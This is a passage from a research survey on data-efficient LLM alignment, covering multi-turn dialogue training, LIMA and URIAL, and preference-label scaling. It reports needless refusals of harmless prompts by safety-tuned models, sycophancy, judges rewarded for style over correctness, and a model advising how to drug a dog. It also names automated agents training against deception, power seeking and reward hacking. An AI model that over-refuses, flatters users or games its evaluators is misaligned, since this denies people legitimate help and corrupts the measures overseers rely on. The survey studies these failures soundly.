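Models from 2026 do better on a related test. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HICO-Bench, which has 180 everyday situations in which two agents must agree on a plan although each knows something the other doesn't. When the conversation ends, both agents record the plan separately. A program checks that the records match and that the plan satisfies both agents' private conditions, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the plan. GPT-4o, one of the models that got lost in the 2025 study, passed both checks in 51% of cases. GPT-6 Astra passed in 81% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 83%.

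The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, passed only 20% of the time, compared with 55% for Qwen3.8-27B and 64% for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. Size may explain part of this difference, but the models also belong to different generations. Nobody gave the models the same facts in a single message for comparison, so a low score could have causes other than the length of the conversation.

### When a question is worth its round

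In one situation Kang and colleagues describe, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. She wants him to look over a slide if she can attend, or present in her place if she can't, but Leo doesn't know whether she can. Offering to take over sounds kind but is wrong if Maya can be there. Every situation in HICO-Bench has two such versions, built so that no plan is right in both. An agent that makes the same offer either way can succeed in at most half of the versions.

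Whether Leo should ask depends on how likely he is to guess wrong and how hard a wrong guess would be to fix. Suppose a question takes one round and repairing a wrong guess takes three. If q is the probability of guessing wrong, guessing adds 3q rounds on average, so asking takes fewer rounds when q is above one third. With Maya's two cases equally likely, q is one half, so Leo should ask. If the only doubt is what date to put on a letter, a mistake takes seconds to fix, so the model should write the draft without asking. If the wrong plan can't be undone, as when Leo has told the client that he will present, even a small chance of error justifies the question.

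Training on single answers can teach a model to ask questions too rarely. Suppose a labeler compares two replies to Maya, one that promises to take over and one that asks whether she can attend. The labeler may prefer the promise because it looks more helpful than a question that delays the work. The comparison leaves out the later rounds in which Maya corrects the plan. RLHF and DPO then make the confident promise more probable, and the conversation gets longer even though a labeler would have preferred each of the model's answers when judging it alone.

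Ratings of the finished conversation don't fully solve this. Of the conversations that a model judge rated 8 or more out of 10 for goal completion, 36% failed the checks in HICO-Bench. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54), but it passed the checks in 52% of cases, compared with 83% for Gemini.

Several methods therefore train on what happens after an answer. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had a second model play the user for the next few turns, and rewarded an answer for how these simulated conversations went. The reward increased with task success and engagement, and decreased with the length of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. This is better evidence about users than any simulated dialogue, but it measures time rather than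 rounds, and a model can save time with shorter answers or better questions without reducing the number of rounds.

Kang and colleagues assign credit to individual turns. After each turn, they ask Leo's model which plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and they check the plan in both versions of the situation. A plan that works in its own version is worth 0.25. That plan earns a further 0.10 if the deciding fact has come out in both conversations and the plan formed in the other version would fail in this one. A turn that brings out the fact and corrects a wrong plan can therefore receive 0.35. The final turn receives the reward for the whole conversation minus the credit already given, so the total stays the same and a model can't gain by adding turns. Asking a question earns no credit in itself, because Maya may mention the fact unprompted.

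This raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 20.4% to 28.3%. Standard reinforcement learning, which gave the same reward only at the end, reached 25.0%. The two methods differ by eight of the 240 test cases, which could be chance. The improvement over the untrained model is more credible, but the model still failed in most cases.

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) adapted DPO to conversations. They had GPT-4o find the turn where a conversation went wrong. Their model then continued from there five times, and they compared a stretch of the best continuation with a stretch of the original.

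This raises a mathematical difficulty. In ordinary DPO, the term β × log Z cancels because both answers follow the same prompt. In a conversation, the two versions have different histories after the first changed turn. Ma and colleagues rewrite the reward so that the term is the same for every turn. A good stretch of m turns compared with a bad stretch of n turns then leaves

(m − n) × β × log Z,

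which disappears only if both stretches have the same number of turns. The experiments roughly agree. When the bad stretch had three turns and the good one had one, the trained model could no longer hold a conversation.

In the SOTOPIA benchmark, two models play characters with private goals, and a language model rates the result. When two copies of Llama 3.1 8B talked to each other, they scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching their goals after training to imitate GPT-4-turbo. Further training on single turns raised the score only to 7.95, while training on stretches of three turns raised it to 8.40 and stretches of five to 8.34. The score was 8.56 when GPT-4o chose the length of each stretch.

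All these preference-trained agents produced more text than the one trained only by imitation. Ma and colleagues argue that good social strategies need more words. To check whether length alone explained the gain, they stopped conversations once their agent had spoken ten times, and it still did better than agents trained with other multi-turn methods. But the training gave the model no incentive to finish early.

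### Turns per dialogue

The September 2026 study *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* makes it possible to compare how long conversations last under different kinds of training. Gong, Xu and colleagues ran each method on the same 450 SOTOPIA dialogues, with a limit of 20 turns. They count one action by either character as a turn, so two turns make roughly one round.

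The researchers started from Qwen3.5-4B, which could already follow instructions, and used the original model as the partner in every dialogue. One version only received an added instruction to be brief. Another was trained by supervised fine-tuning on dialogues in which a 27-billion-parameter model played its role. A third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the small model wrote its own turns and the large one scored them word by word. They also compared Sotopia-RL, a published model trained by reinforcement learning on ratings of individual utterances, and their own method, TACT.

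| Method | Turns, all dialogues | Turns, hard dialogues | Goal score, all (0–10) | Word fragments written by the agent, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.06 | 11.26 | 4.33 | 300 |
| Instruction to be brief | 13.04 | 10.23 | 4.69 | 235 |
| SFT on a larger model's dialogues | 10.95 | 8.39 | 4.84 | 293 |
| On-policy distillation | 11.10 | 8.03 | 4.96 | 275 |
| SFT, then SDPO | 14.40 | 10.99 | 5.28 | 436 |
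| Sotopia-RL | 16.88 | 15.63 | 4.79 | 1,104 |
| TACT | 14.22 | 11.67 | 5.61 | 281 |

SFT on the larger model's dialogues shortened conversations by about two turns, or one round, and raised the goal score. The 95% intervals for the number of turns don't overlap (12.3 to 13.8 before training, 10.3 to 11.7 after). Of the results in the table, this one comes closest to confirming the 2023 claim in another setting. An instruction to be brief reduced the number of words but barely changed the number of turns, except on the hard dialogues.

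Preference training and reinforcement learning are associated with longer conversations. Sotopia-RL used almost 17 turns, but it is built on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the difference from 13 turns can't be attributed to its training. SDPO allows a fairer comparison because the researchers applied it to the same 4-billion-parameter model, and the average rose from 13.06 to 14.40 turns. The scoring may encourage longer conversations, because the judge rates seven aspects of a dialogue, including how much the character learned and whether the relationship improved, and none of these ratings falls merely because the dialogue is long.

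However, a low number of turns doesn't always mean quick success. SOTOPIA dialogues also end when a character walks away or the exchange stalls, and with goal scores between 4 and 6, many must have ended with the goal only partly achieved. Testing the 2023 claim would require counting the turns each model needs to reach a fixed goal score, which the table doesn't include.

TACT shows how rewarding efficient single turns can increase the number of turns in a conversation. At each turn, the larger model proposes two alternatives to the small model's message. One says the same thing in fewer words, and the other may change the strategy. For each version, the program generates one reply from the partner and measures how much more probable the exchange has made the text of the character's goal. It then divides this gain by the turn's length and picks the alternative with the highest ratio, provided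 it meets some minimum conditions.

Suppose a short proposal gains 0.02 with 20 word fragments and a fuller one gains 0.03 with 40. The short proposal scores higher, at 0.001 per fragment against 0.00075, although it makes less progress and may leave more for later turns, which the score doesn't count. Training only on the shorter wordings gave 14.60 turns of few words each, while training only on the changed strategies gave 13.02 turns and about a quarter more words in total.

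Gong and colleagues also tested whether the choice made at a single turn improves the outcome of the conversation. For 153 turns taken from training, they continued the conversation to its end from both the original version of the turn and the version TACT had chosen. The chosen version improved the final goal score by only 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.14, and did not shorten the rest of the conversation. One reply from the partner evidently predicts the rest of the conversation poorly. TACT still had the highest goal score after training, but the researchers selected which saved version of it to report, so its lead over the other methods may be somewhat overstated.

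How training changes the number of turns also depends on the conversation partner and the subject. With a Llama partner, the average rose from 14.99 turns before training to 16.16 after TACT. On AgentSense, a different set of social situations, the same trained model needed 12.47 messages instead of 14.25, and its success rate rose from 48.4% to 54.2%.

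## Training on a thousand examples

Alpaca, the model Liu and colleagues started from, had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) reported better answers from a model trained on 1,000 examples. This is the classic evidence that alignment training needs little data, and much of the later work tries to explain the result or find where it stops holding.

### One thousand good answers

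The team started from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model, and used only SFT, without reinforcement learning or preference labels. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 tasks from an existing research collection. They wrote the other 200 examples themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

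These examples reflect more human judgement than their number suggests. Zhou and colleagues took only top answers from Stack Exchange with a score of at least 10, meaning at least ten more votes for the answer than against it. The 400 Stack Exchange answers therefore received at least 4,000 favourable votes in total. The team also used 50 further prompts to choose by hand which saved version of the model to keep, because the usual measure of overfitting did not track the quality of the answers.

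Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65%. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. The team had written 230 of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of the test prompts had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, though, 80% of LIMA's answers met the requirements, compared with 88% in a general sample of 50.

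The crowd workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same 65-billion-parameter base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The two models differ only in their training data, but GPT-3 wrote Alpaca's answers, so the examples differ in quality as well as number. Nobody tested how the model would perform if trained on 52,000 answers of LIMA's quality.

Zhou and colleagues tested the number of training examples separately from their quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and had gpt-3.5-turbo rate the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than the one trained on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Making the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16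 times larger did not improve the score.

That flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge was the model that Zheng and colleagues later fooled with padded lists in 91% of cases, so its scores may not have reflected real differences. The additional examples also came from the same source as the first ones, so they added little variety. Zhou and colleagues conclude that variety and quality matter more than quantity.

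LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and in six of ten live chats the model failed to follow a request within three rounds. The team added 30 dialogues and retrained the model from the start. Failures, which a user would have had to correct, fell from 15 in 42 answers to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent answers rose from 45% to 76%. The test was small, with ten chats rated by the model's own developers, but the difference is too large to be chance. The test is also a rare direct measurement of how feedback in training reduces the corrections users have to make.

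### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. Training then only has to show a base model that an answer should follow a question, and a small number of examples can do that.

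The hypothesis has two implications for model size that Zhou and colleagues don't state. A larger model should stop improving at a higher level, because that level should depend on what the model learned in pretraining. The number of examples needed to reach that level should stay the same or fall as models grow, because it should depend mainly on how many formats the model has to learn. The *LIMA* experiments offer one hint that smaller models may need more examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 examples could be enough, but training was more stable with at least 2,000.

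This differs from the 2023 claim that the final level itself hardly changes with size. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect so little change if the larger model learned more in pretraining.

### Three examples in the prompt

If alignment training mostly teaches style, comparing a model's word choices before and after training should show it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the aligned version of Llama-2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. For each word fragment in the answers, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's choice. That choice was also the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions, and among its top three in 92.2%. Where the two models disagreed, the aligned model had mostly chosen words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the disagreement was rarely about facts.

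The percentages understate the change. The base model was always continuing the aligned model's text, so the answer it had to extend was already appropriate. Whether an answer to a harmful request opens with "Sorry" or "Sure" can determine the next two hundred fragments, yet it counts as one position. Even with 77.7% agreement, a model writing alone would probably soon diverge from the aligned model's answer. If agreement at each position were independent, the chance of ten matches in a row would be 0.777^10, or about 8%.

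Lin and colleagues then tried to align base models without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts three example answers and a description of a good assistant into the prompt, about 1,000 word fragments in all. Language models rated the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. URIAL raised the average for the Llama-2 7B base model from 2.90 to 4.33, just below the aligned version's 4.47. It raised the 70-billion-parameter base model from 3.33 to 4.74, above the aligned version's 4.67. With only one example in the prompt, the larger base model still scored 4.62.

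This fits the prediction that larger models need fewer examples. But Mistral 7B, which is no larger than the small Llama, also scored higher with URIAL (4.63) than after its developer's fine-tuning (4.44), so the quality of pretraining may matter as much as size. All these scores are close to the maximum of 5.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on both turns of MT-Bench. In the table, "Trained" means the developer's own aligned version of the model.

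| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, trained | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

In the Llama-2 family, the trained model's first-turn advantage over the prompted one disappears at 70 billion parameters. In the Llama-3 family, it only falls from 1.45 points to 1.25. From Llama-2 to Llama-3, the trained 70-billion-parameter model gained 1.59 points and the prompted one only 0.10. Either Meta's alignment training had become much better, or better pretraining had produced abilities that prompting with three examples could not bring out. Either way, URIAL's success on Llama-2 70B is weak evidence about large models in general.

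The gap is wider on the second turn, partly because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. With two-turn examples, the Llama 3.1 8B base model improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on the second turn, but the trained version scored 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success doesn't come from the examples. Lin and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. With that setting, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

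Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the style of the examples is enough to improve the score. They paired each example question with an answer to a different question from the same category, which kept the style right but made the content wrong. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 6.26, no better than the 6.25 it got without examples, while correct answers gave 6.95. Showing the answers without any questions gave 6.83, nearly as good as the correct pairs. The model evidently learned most of what it needed from good answers alone, but pairing them with the wrong questions cancelled the benefit.

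Adding examples to the prompt raised first-turn scores until they levelled off at somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. With Mistral, SFT on the same data matched prompting up to 50 examples and then kept improving towards 4,000. With Llama 3.1 8B, SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match a prompt containing 20 or 30. SFT also raised second-turn scores, although the training data contained only single exchanges.

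The curve rose here over a range where it had been flat for LIMA's 7-billion-parameter model. The data may explain the difference. Each example came from SkillMix, a dataset built from random combinations of skills, so a larger sample added more variety than a larger sample of forum answers would.

### Tasks on which more examples keep helping

Most of the evidence so far concerns how good an answer seems to a judge. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with objective tests: mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. They trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and found that performance P grew with the number of examples D as a power law,

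P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to the results. Under this law every doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, so a model with 30% accuracy would reach 34.5% after one doubling and 39.6% after two. Each additional example brings less than the one before, but the curve has no point at which examples stop helping. (It must bend eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

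The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full training sets of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 multi-step questions.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from *LIMA*, preferred the first model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. It rewarded a conversational style even when the answer was wrong, though it did favour the more accurate model on multi-step questions. LIMA's own comparisons mostly used human judges and open-ended prompts, where style is a legitimate part of quality,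 but they could not have revealed this kind of weakness in reasoning.

In both Llama families, the 70-billion-parameter models also outperformed the small ones trained on the same data, and their lead tended to grow as the data increased. The team made only a few training runs at 70 billion parameters, but the result suggests that a larger model gains more from additional examples on these tasks. Under the hypothesis, its performance should instead plateau at a higher level.

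Zhou and colleagues never defined what counts as an ability and what counts as a format, and whether all this refutes the hypothesis depends on those definitions. Studies with few examples also don't show how much of ordinary alignment training is superficial. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), they show only that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree.

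Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the undefined words with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches δ:

C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

They then define the same quantity for programs that can use a given model, without counting the model's length. Under these definitions, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one. A program may contain training examples, a few changed parameters or a prompt, so *LIMA* and URIAL are two ways to write a short program.

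Nobody can compute the minimum program length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The team tested models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (the alignment and other training that follows pretraining), much shorter programs gave the same performance.

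This is consistent with both earlier results. A short program is enough to produce the right format and some performance, and a longer one produces the further gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured. But the hypothesis can no longer be judged simply true or false, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit below which a program counts as superficial.

Their measure also excludes the work of finding the program, so it is a poor guide to how much feedback alignment needs. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, tried 100 candidates for a fourth example in URIAL's prompt and scored each resulting prompt on MT-Bench. The best candidate raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. The final prompt contains only four examples, but choosing the fourth took 100 runs of an 80-question test, or at least 8,000 graded answers.

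*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds the same division between format and reasoning in reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In a 1-billion-parameter model, a minimal amount of SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The experiments covered only this size, so they did not test the paper's conjecture that larger base models would need even less SFT.

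### Safety examples and needless refusals

LIMA's training set included 13 examples of how to turn down a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, the model recommended a drug.

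In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe responses, most of them refusals. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general ability tests stayed the same.

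With more safety examples, the models began to mistake harmless prompts for dangerous ones. The team tested them on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training set, treated more than half of these prompts as dangerous. A likely reason is that words such as "shoot" and "kill" appeared in the training data mostly in requests that the model should refuse, so it could learn to react to the word instead of the request. A chart of harmfulness alone would show a plateau or continued improvement even as the model became less useful.

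The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on requests phrased as instructions. As in LIMA, a few examples taught the model a behaviour mainly for the kinds of prompt they covered.

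Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. They say they don't know whether the number of examples needed to bring harmfulness below a given level stays the same as models grow. Further fine-tuning can also erode behaviour that a model learned from light fine-tuning.

### What automated researchers chose

By 2026, AI agents made it possible to compare training sets across far more methods than a human team would try. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small model. Its score was based on how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one,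 across several benchmarks.

In Appendix F.3, the researchers report the size of the main training set for 1,449 of the 1,601 methods. The agents trained five different models, depending on the failure:

| Failure | Model trained | Median number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | about 300 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 350 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 430 to 470 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 430 to 470 |
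| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 430 to 470 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 900 |
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,000 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,490 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 2,010 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 |

Model size can't explain this range, because Olmo-3-7B was trained on about 300 examples for social bias and 2,010 for concealing uncertainty. The amount depended on the behaviour. The agents also chose these amounts themselves, and they are not the smallest that would have worked. Agents working on the same failure could read and extend one another's code, so a training set size that one of them picked early could spread to the rest.

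For most of the ten failures, methods with more data did not tend to score better. The rank correlation between the amount of data and the score is 1 if a method with more data always scores higher and 0 if there is no tendency either way. It was between −0.12 and 0.11 for seven of the failures. For power seeking it was 0.64, and the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average, compared with 530 for the highest-scoring tenth. Hallucination had a similar correlation, but the averages were nearly the same, at 2,730 and 2,845. The correlation for reward hacking was 0.44, but it is based on only 34 methods.

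The amount of data could still matter despite a correlation near zero, because the methods differed in many other ways. Suppose a simple method scores 4 with 500 examples and 6 with 1,000, while a better one scores 18 with 250 examples and 20 with 500. Doubling the data adds two points in both cases. But on a chart of all four results, the larger sets seem to do worse, because the better method happens to use less data. The fixed half hour of training could also hide a benefit of more data, since a larger set leaves time for fewer passes over each example. Chen and colleagues note that their comparison is observational, and that only an experiment that adds data to a fixed method could measure the effect of quantity. Raghavendra and colleagues ran that kind of experiment, and more data helped on their tasks.

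A separate experiment on sycophancy shows how much the training method can matter. When the agents could use only plain SFT, on almost any data, their best result closed 4.5% of the gap. Their best result rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restriction on the method. Each figure comes from a single search on one 2-billion-parameter model.

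The agents also ran into needless refusals. One search on a 32-billion-parameter model targeted ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. The version with the highest safety score, 48, refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model, so the rules excluded it. The best permitted version scored 22. Of the 73 excluded versions, 69 showed this increase in needless refusals.

In one test, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 assembled the training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Published alignment methods for open models have used several hundred thousand preference labels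 or more. But the audit covered only those ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had used it to select the data. Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the 2,400 examples are only those in the winning solution.

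## How gains grow with the number of preference labels

A preference label holds at most one bit of information, far less than a written example, so training may need a great many labels. Among studies that keep model size about the same, results differ on whether later labels still help.

### A curve with a ceiling

In *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024) trained the Mistral 7B base model on three public datasets using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. One comparison can supply two such judgements, so the dataset sizes below count judgements, not pairs. They saved versions of the model during a single pass through each dataset and used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with the dataset's target answers.

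| Share of the data seen | Anthropic HH Golden (85,074) | OpenAssistant (28,334) | UltraFeedback (122,270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 78.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 10.4% | 23.7% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 17.5% | 24.0% |
| 75% | 83.2% | 21.7% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 82.7% | 24.7% | 26.9% |

To these win rates they fitted the curve

R(x) = r − (r − a) × e^(−bx),

where x is the percentage of the data seen, a is the win rate before training, r is the ceiling and b sets how fast the curve approaches it. Each further percent of the data closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. The curve is halfway to the ceiling at x = log 2 / b. With the fitted values of b (0.3, 0.02 and 0.055, in the order of the table), this takes about 2,000 judgements for the Anthropic data, 9,800 for OpenAssistant and 15,400 for UltraFeedback.

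The Anthropic data show a sharp bend, with the win rate rising by 60 points over the first tenth of the data and by 4 over the rest. The evidence for a ceiling is weaker for the other two datasets. In all three fits, the ceiling r equals the highest measured win rate to four decimal places, so it was not estimated independently of that measurement. On OpenAssistant, the highest win rate was also the last one measured, 3 points above the one before.

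Khera and colleagues also selected small subsets by how much each judgement added to the set's variety. About 3,000 judgements selected from the Anthropic data gave a win rate of 84.9%, higher than with the whole dataset. A selected tenth of each of the other two datasets gave 21.7% and 25.2%, slightly lower than with the full datasets. Their random-tenth baselines have exactly the same win rates as the models saved after 10% of the full runs, so they are probably the same models. A complete training run on a random tenth might have done better.

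More labels can also make a model worse. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compared SFT and DPO at different sample counts on Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version. With DPO, the instruction-tuned model became less harmful and kept getting better at following instructions as the samples increased, while the base model got considerably worse. On a toxicity test where higher scores are better, training on harmlessness labels with DPO raised the instruction-tuned model from 1.27 to 3.52 and lowered the base model from 1.26 to −3.70. The researchers suspect that a base model represents the reward too poorly for DPO to work. With SFT, the base model generally improved, while the instruction-tuned model often did worse on general tests. Whether more samples help or hurt therefore depends on the method and on earlier training,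 even when the number of parameters is the same.

### Two curves that look alike

Suppose one laboratory's win rate after n labels follows 67 − 12 × e^(−n/10,000), which has a ceiling of 67%, while another laboratory's win rate rises six points with every tenfold increase in labels.

| Labels | Curve with a ceiling | Six points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| 10,000 | 62.6% | 62.0% |
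| 100,000 | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 67.0% | 80.0% |

From 1,000 to 100,000 labels, the curves stay within two points of each other, a gap that is hard to detect with a test of 1,000 prompts, which has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On a linear axis, both curves look flat near 100,000 labels, because even the second gains only 0.27 points between 90,000 and 100,000. If the chart runs to a million labels, the second curve's first six-point gain takes up less than 1% of the width and its last takes up 90%. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in labels has the same width, the second curve is a straight line and the first bends and goes flat.

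The second laboratory may still decide to stop, but its budget would then be the limit, since each further gain of six points costs ten times as much as the last.

The OpenAssistant results look more like the second curve. The win rate was 10.4% after a quarter of the data, 17.5% after half and 24.7% after all of it, so each doubling added about 7.1 points. A straight line on a logarithmic axis through the first two of these points predicts 21.7% after three quarters, which is what Khera and colleagues measured. The 15.2% after a tenth of the data fits neither curve. For UltraFeedback, a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits the five trained versions about as well as the published curve does, because a tenfold range of data is too narrow to distinguish the two shapes.

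In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold range. They followed a design by Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model, here with 70 billion parameters, takes the place of human judges. For each new prompt, the trained reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the large model scored the pick. With the smallest reward model, of 0.6 billion parameters, the gain in score followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels almost exactly (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The plain logarithm fitted nearly as well (0.990), while growth in proportion to the number of labels fitted much worse (0.571). Under the best-fitting law, each tenfold increase in labels adds slightly less than the one before, but always adds something. The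 same law fitted well for reward models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and also when about a third of the labels were wrong at random. The team did not test a curve that levels off, so the gain could still have a very high ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth by treating alignment as a search for the best answer among many. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold widening of the search helps less. They prove an upper limit for their simplified setting:

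gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ the spread of quality among answers, p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K how far training may move the policy from the starting model. The smaller of the two quantities in the minimum sets the limit. If p is 0.01 and K is 6, the limit is 3.26σ with 10,000 labels. It is 3.46σ with either 100,000 or a million, because the term with K is then the smaller one. If K were large enough, the limit with a million labels would be 4.45σ. A laboratory that buys more labels but keeps the same drift penalty may therefore see gains level off and blame the labels or the model, when the cause is the penalty.

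The loss function is another possible cause. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer widens during training. Under DPO it keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. Under IPO, a variant with a squared loss, it approaches a fixed value exponentially. These are the two shapes from the worked example. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, DPO's gap also stops growing, at

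(1/β) × log((1 − ε)/ε),

or about 22 for β = 0.1 and 10% wrong labels. Time here means training steps, and a wider gap need not mean better answers. But the measurements by Khera and colleagues mix steps with data, since a version saved after a tenth of the data has also had only a tenth of the training. Their curves may bend partly because of the loss function.

### Collecting labels while the model learns

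All the datasets so far existed before training began. For *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead collected labels on answers that the model wrote as it improved. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, after SFT but before any RLHF, and went through 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. The model wrote answers to each prompt, two of which were sent out for comparison, and each choice between two answers counted as one label.

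No person made these choices. A simulator did, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each answer a reward, turned the two rewards into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the choice at random with that probability. The team compared four ways of using the labels:

- **Offline.** The starting model writes all the answers. The team trains a reward model on all the labels, then trains the policy against it.
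- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the team retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far. The improved policy writes the next answers.
- **Online.** Both models change a little after every batch, so the answers always come from the current policy.
- **Information-directed.** The procedure is the same as online, but the program chooses which two answers to compare.

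The weakness of the offline version is that no new label corrects the reward model once the policy has drifted from the starting model.
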